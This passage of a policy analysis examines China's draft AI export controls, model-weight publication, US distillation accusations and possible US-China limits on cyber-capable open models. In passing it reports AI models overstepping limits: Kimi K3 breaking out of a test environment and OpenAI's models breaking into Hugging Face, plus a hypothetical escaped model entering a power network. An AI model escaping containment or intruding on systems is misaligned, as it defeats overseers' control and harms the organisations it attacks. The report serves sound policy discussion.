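The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it does not affect the copies of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 already in circulation. Moonshot's unpublished training methods for K3 could still need a licence, and so could Z.ai's for GLM-5.3 if that model made the top ten. The exemption also gives developers a reason to publish their next models before the final rules take effect.

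### How a model leaves the country

AI models can cross borders without being physically carried, so MOFCOM had to decide what counts as an export. The main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to MOFCOM answers that the Chinese technology site ITHome reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*.

Suppose Z.ai builds a successor to GLM-5.3 that passes one of the thresholds, and a foreign bank wants to use it to search its own code for flaws. Z.ai can let the bank use the model through its online service without an export licence for the model, because the weights stay in China. If Z.ai moves the weights to its own computers abroad, it needs a licence but may get one automatically. If it gives the bank the weights, it needs an ordinary licence.

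But if Z.ai publishes the weights for the whole world, it can again use the automatic procedure, under which MOFCOM promises that companies can basically export as soon as they report the export. Publishing the weights could therefore take less paperwork than giving the model to one known bank, even though anyone could then download them, including that bank and criminals.

The treatment of online services makes more sense as a security measure, because the developer keeps control of the model. Washington was stricter in June, when it treated online access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as requiring a licence. MOFCOM's answer concerns large models, so it is less clear whether a foreign customer could freely use a specialised flaw-finding service that fell under the separate entry on vulnerabilities.

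Z.ai also sells its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's. Putting an unpublished, restricted model there would probably require an ordinary licence, because Amazon owns the computers. Publishing the model first would remove that requirement, so the rules as drafted favour openness even for a company that would rather sell its model privately.

### Registration before the rules are final

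One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they sell listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreigner take control of it. MOFCOM can extend this requirement to other cases. It also covers exports already under way on that date.

Registration notifies the government but doesn't require its approval. Companies decide whether a technology is on the list, then report the recipient, the intended use and the expected price. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that required registration while the rules were still a draft. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing is collecting information to decide what to license. The form also covers exports made without a contract, possibly to include open-weight releases.

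DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October and then completed open-weight releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The information came from a social media account run by the state broadcaster, which had an interest in showing the system worked smoothly. Still, two of China's best-known developers released models within a week of the announcement, so the registration requirement did not stop open releases.

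The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. An Akin article from 20 November still describes the bans and licences as proposals and the scope of registration as unsettled. Until the ministries issue the final catalogue, registration is the only new duty that binds companies.

### Models with less hacking skill

Some developers changed their models before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its newest Qwen model without publishing the weights, a change for one of the most downloaded families of open-weight models.

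The draft is a likely reason, but the companies had others. In October the American security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had also broken out of a test environment at the British AI Security Institute, although it did not then attack other companies' websites. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities were approaching the point where they could do real harm. Keeping the weights private also makes it easier for Alibaba to charge for the model.

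Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that leaving attack material out of the training data balances cost and effect well but cannot remove all the risk. Any hacking skill that comes from general programming ability would remain.

Anyone with the weights can also train the removed skill back in. Z.ai got from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in about two months without a new base model, and a well-funded intelligence service could try something similar with a weakened model. Most criminals would find this much harder than getting around a refusal, so removing the skill probably protects best against them. Independent tests of Hy4 and K3.1 Pro on the exploit tasks that GLM-5.3 completed would show how much skill the developers removed.

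The cuts also hurt defenders, since a Chinese bank may need the model to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. Ding and Anderson report that the new models have better defensive skills, which may partly make up for this, and Chinese companies can still use GLM-5.3. A developer can also keep a stronger version for itself or the government, because export rules apply only to what leaves the country.

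### Safety or strategic advantage

MOFCOM presents the controls as a safety measure. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, its spokesperson warned that AI that writes malicious code could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if "non-state actors or malicious entities" acquired it. The spokesperson also said the revision was routine and not directed against any country.

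Others see an effort to keep valuable technology at home. A commentary from the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* ("Who are China's tougher export restrictions aimed at?"), argues that China has gone from fearing that others will cut it off to having leverage of its own. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* also speak of preventing "the outflow of core technologies". Charles Li of TeamT5, the Taiwanese company that tracks Chinese hackers, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly regards its models' cyber abilities as strategic assets.

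The rest of the list supports the second view. Methods for making solar cells are no use for hacking, yet solar technology accounts for 12 of the 40 entries. Beijing has also used the catalogue as a bargaining tool before. In 2020 it added algorithms after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. ChinaTalk notes that most additions in recent years have concerned materials such as rare earths, for which other countries depend on China.

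MOFCOM has also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for joint projects and shared technology. China could thus choose to offer friendly countries its technology on better terms, much as Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners. On 26 October the ministry published another set of draft rules, which would let it punish foreigners who infringe Chinese trade secrets in ways that endanger national security, according to National Law Review's *China’s Ministry of Commerce Releases Draft Provisions Targeting Foreign Entities* (2026).

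But a government determined to hoard its best models would not approve the publication of their weights almost automatically. This also counts against the safety explanation, because criminals can get a model most easily when its weights are published. A more convincing explanation is that Beijing wants to know what its companies are releasing and to be able to refuse them licences later, while keeping the foreign users that open models attract now.

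The purpose also differs from entry to entry. The ban on malicious-code technology fits the safety explanation well, while the controls on chip designs and model architecture mainly protect Chinese companies' inventions. Xi Jinping would see less conflict between these purposes than foreign analysts do. In a 2020 speech that ChinaTalk quotes, he said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

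Neither the bans nor the licences restrict how Chinese agencies use these tools at home, so the Ministry of State Security, for example, could continue to receive software flaws from 360. Although the draft addresses the risk of hacking tools leaving China, it hardly addresses the danger the Chinese state poses to other countries.

### American threats over distillation

Washington has focused on how Chinese models are made. In July, after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, senior American officials talked about investigating Chinese developers and possibly imposing sanctions for intellectual property theft. MOFCOM objected to the accusations, which it considered groundless, in a 27 July statement translated by Sinocism (2026).

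On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cyber defence agency CISA went further in a joint warning that accused Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale" and advised American developers on how to prevent it. Zaobao's *中国商务部：蒸馏是AI领域通行做法 不应被政治化* reports that the warning concerned six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. American officials said Beijing may have known about the distillation, and that it could save Chinese companies money and improve China's military and hacking capabilities.

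MOFCOM replied the next day that distillation is a normal technique, that American companies distil Chinese models too, and that bans on whole regions, like Anthropic's, are unfair terms imposed by dominant companies. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as an excuse to hold back Chinese AI. The charge of a double standard is only partly fair, because Chinese developers publish their weights for others to build on, while Anthropic forbids Chinese companies to use Claude at all. But MOFCOM has a point that the warning mixed security with commerce, since the American companies it protected also compete with the Chinese developers.

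Sanctions could make it harder for a Chinese developer to rent computers abroad or sell through American cloud services. They could also discourage other companies from distilling American models, though GLM-5.3 seems to have learned to write exploits mostly through its own training. They would do little to stop hacking with models that are already public.

Open-weight models leave Washington with few other options. An order like the June directive would have no effect on GLM-5.3, and American limits on open-weight releases would not bind Z.ai. Criminals would ignore a ban on using Chinese models in the United States, so it would mostly affect companies that obey the law, such as Hugging Face, which needed a Chinese model to investigate a break-in. The government can do more by helping organisations repair their software before the next model arrives.

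### Whether controls make rivals build faster

A common objection to export controls is that they push the excluded country to build its own version. Zhou Hongyi cited the June directive as a reason for China to do so when he presented 360's tools 12 days later. But 360 can't have built the tools in response to the directive, because it was already promoting its flaw-finding agents in April.

Z.ai is a better example because it had time to react. It announced GLM-5.3 four months after Mythos Preview and two months after the directive, and presented the model as a challenge to the restrictions. But Anthropic's announcement alone showed developers that a model could do this work, and Z.ai would have had a commercial reason to match Mythos Preview even if Anthropic had sold it in China.

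Exclusion has two opposite effects on a rival's progress. It can increase the effort a country puts in, but it also makes the work harder, because developers can't study the product or learn from its answers. Put simply:

time to catch up = work needed ÷ effort per month

If exclusion doubles the work, the rival has to more than double its effort to finish sooner. Chinese developers are short of chips, so they would struggle to do that for a whole frontier model, but it is easier for a single skill. For example, a developer that raised the share of post-training devoted to security from 5 to 15 per cent would triple its effort there and cut everything else by only about a tenth. These figures are invented, but they suggest that controls are more likely to backfire on a narrow skill such as hacking than on AI as a whole.

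There is little evidence that controls sped up China's progress, even in hacking. The clearest effect so far is on Chinese politics, where Zhou and others could cite an American order as proof that the country needed its own model. That argument may bring such projects more money and computing power over the next few years.

China's controls could have the same effect elsewhere. Companies in many countries build products on Chinese open-weight models. They can keep using the copies they have, but their access to the next version would depend on a Chinese licence, even if Beijing now promises to grant it automatically. Gary Ng, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told the Associated Press that the world's access to technology is becoming more fragmented (KSAT, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, 2026).

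### What the two governments could agree on

The two governments were also talking while they drafted controls against each other. MOFCOM said on 9 September that Xi and Trump had agreed to hold official talks on AI. KSAT reports that by mid-October the two sides had made progress on AI safety and on a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

Such a mechanism could help with accidents. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the victim needed days to learn who was responsible. If an American model had escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's network instead, officials in Beijing might have taken the intrusion for the start of an attack. A quick message from Washington could give them a reason to wait. The sender would not have to reveal any exploits, but it would have to admit it had lost control of a model.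 The receiver would have to believe the message, which could be difficult because a government caught spying could falsely blame a runaway agent.

Notification doesn't limit what either country builds, and an agreement that did would be difficult to verify. Such an agreement could measure training runs against China's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which also appears in President Biden's 2023 order on AI and in a California law. Runs of that size need large data centres, which are hard to hide. But GLM-5.3 probably needed less than a tenth as many operations, and Z.ai added its hacking skill in post-training, so inspectors who watched only the largest training runs would have missed it.

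A ban on possessing such models would be even harder to verify. The weights of GLM-5.3 fit on a few ordinary hard drives, and an intelligence agency could run a secret model in a data centre that also does harmless work. Neither government is likely to let the other inspect its own intelligence agencies' computers.

An agreement about publication would be much easier to enforce. Everyone can see whether a developer has released a model's weights, and anyone with enough chips can test them. Suppose the two governments agreed that their companies would not publish a model able to complete more than 1 per cent of attempts on a test like ExploitBench. If a model failed all 410 attempts, testers could be about 95 per cent confident that its real success rate was below 0.7 per cent (roughly 3 ÷ 410), provided the attempts were independent. They would also have to retrain the model on attacks and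 test it again, since hackers could retrain it too.

Both governments have some interest in limiting the open release of cyber-capable models, because criminals with a free model can attack Chinese hospitals as easily as American ones. The limit would not cover either country's secret models, so it is less ambitious but easier to accept. Beijing would have to refuse some of the licences it now plans to grant automatically, and Washington would have to hold American developers to the same limit. Chinese companies would lose more, because they rely on open weights to win customers abroad.
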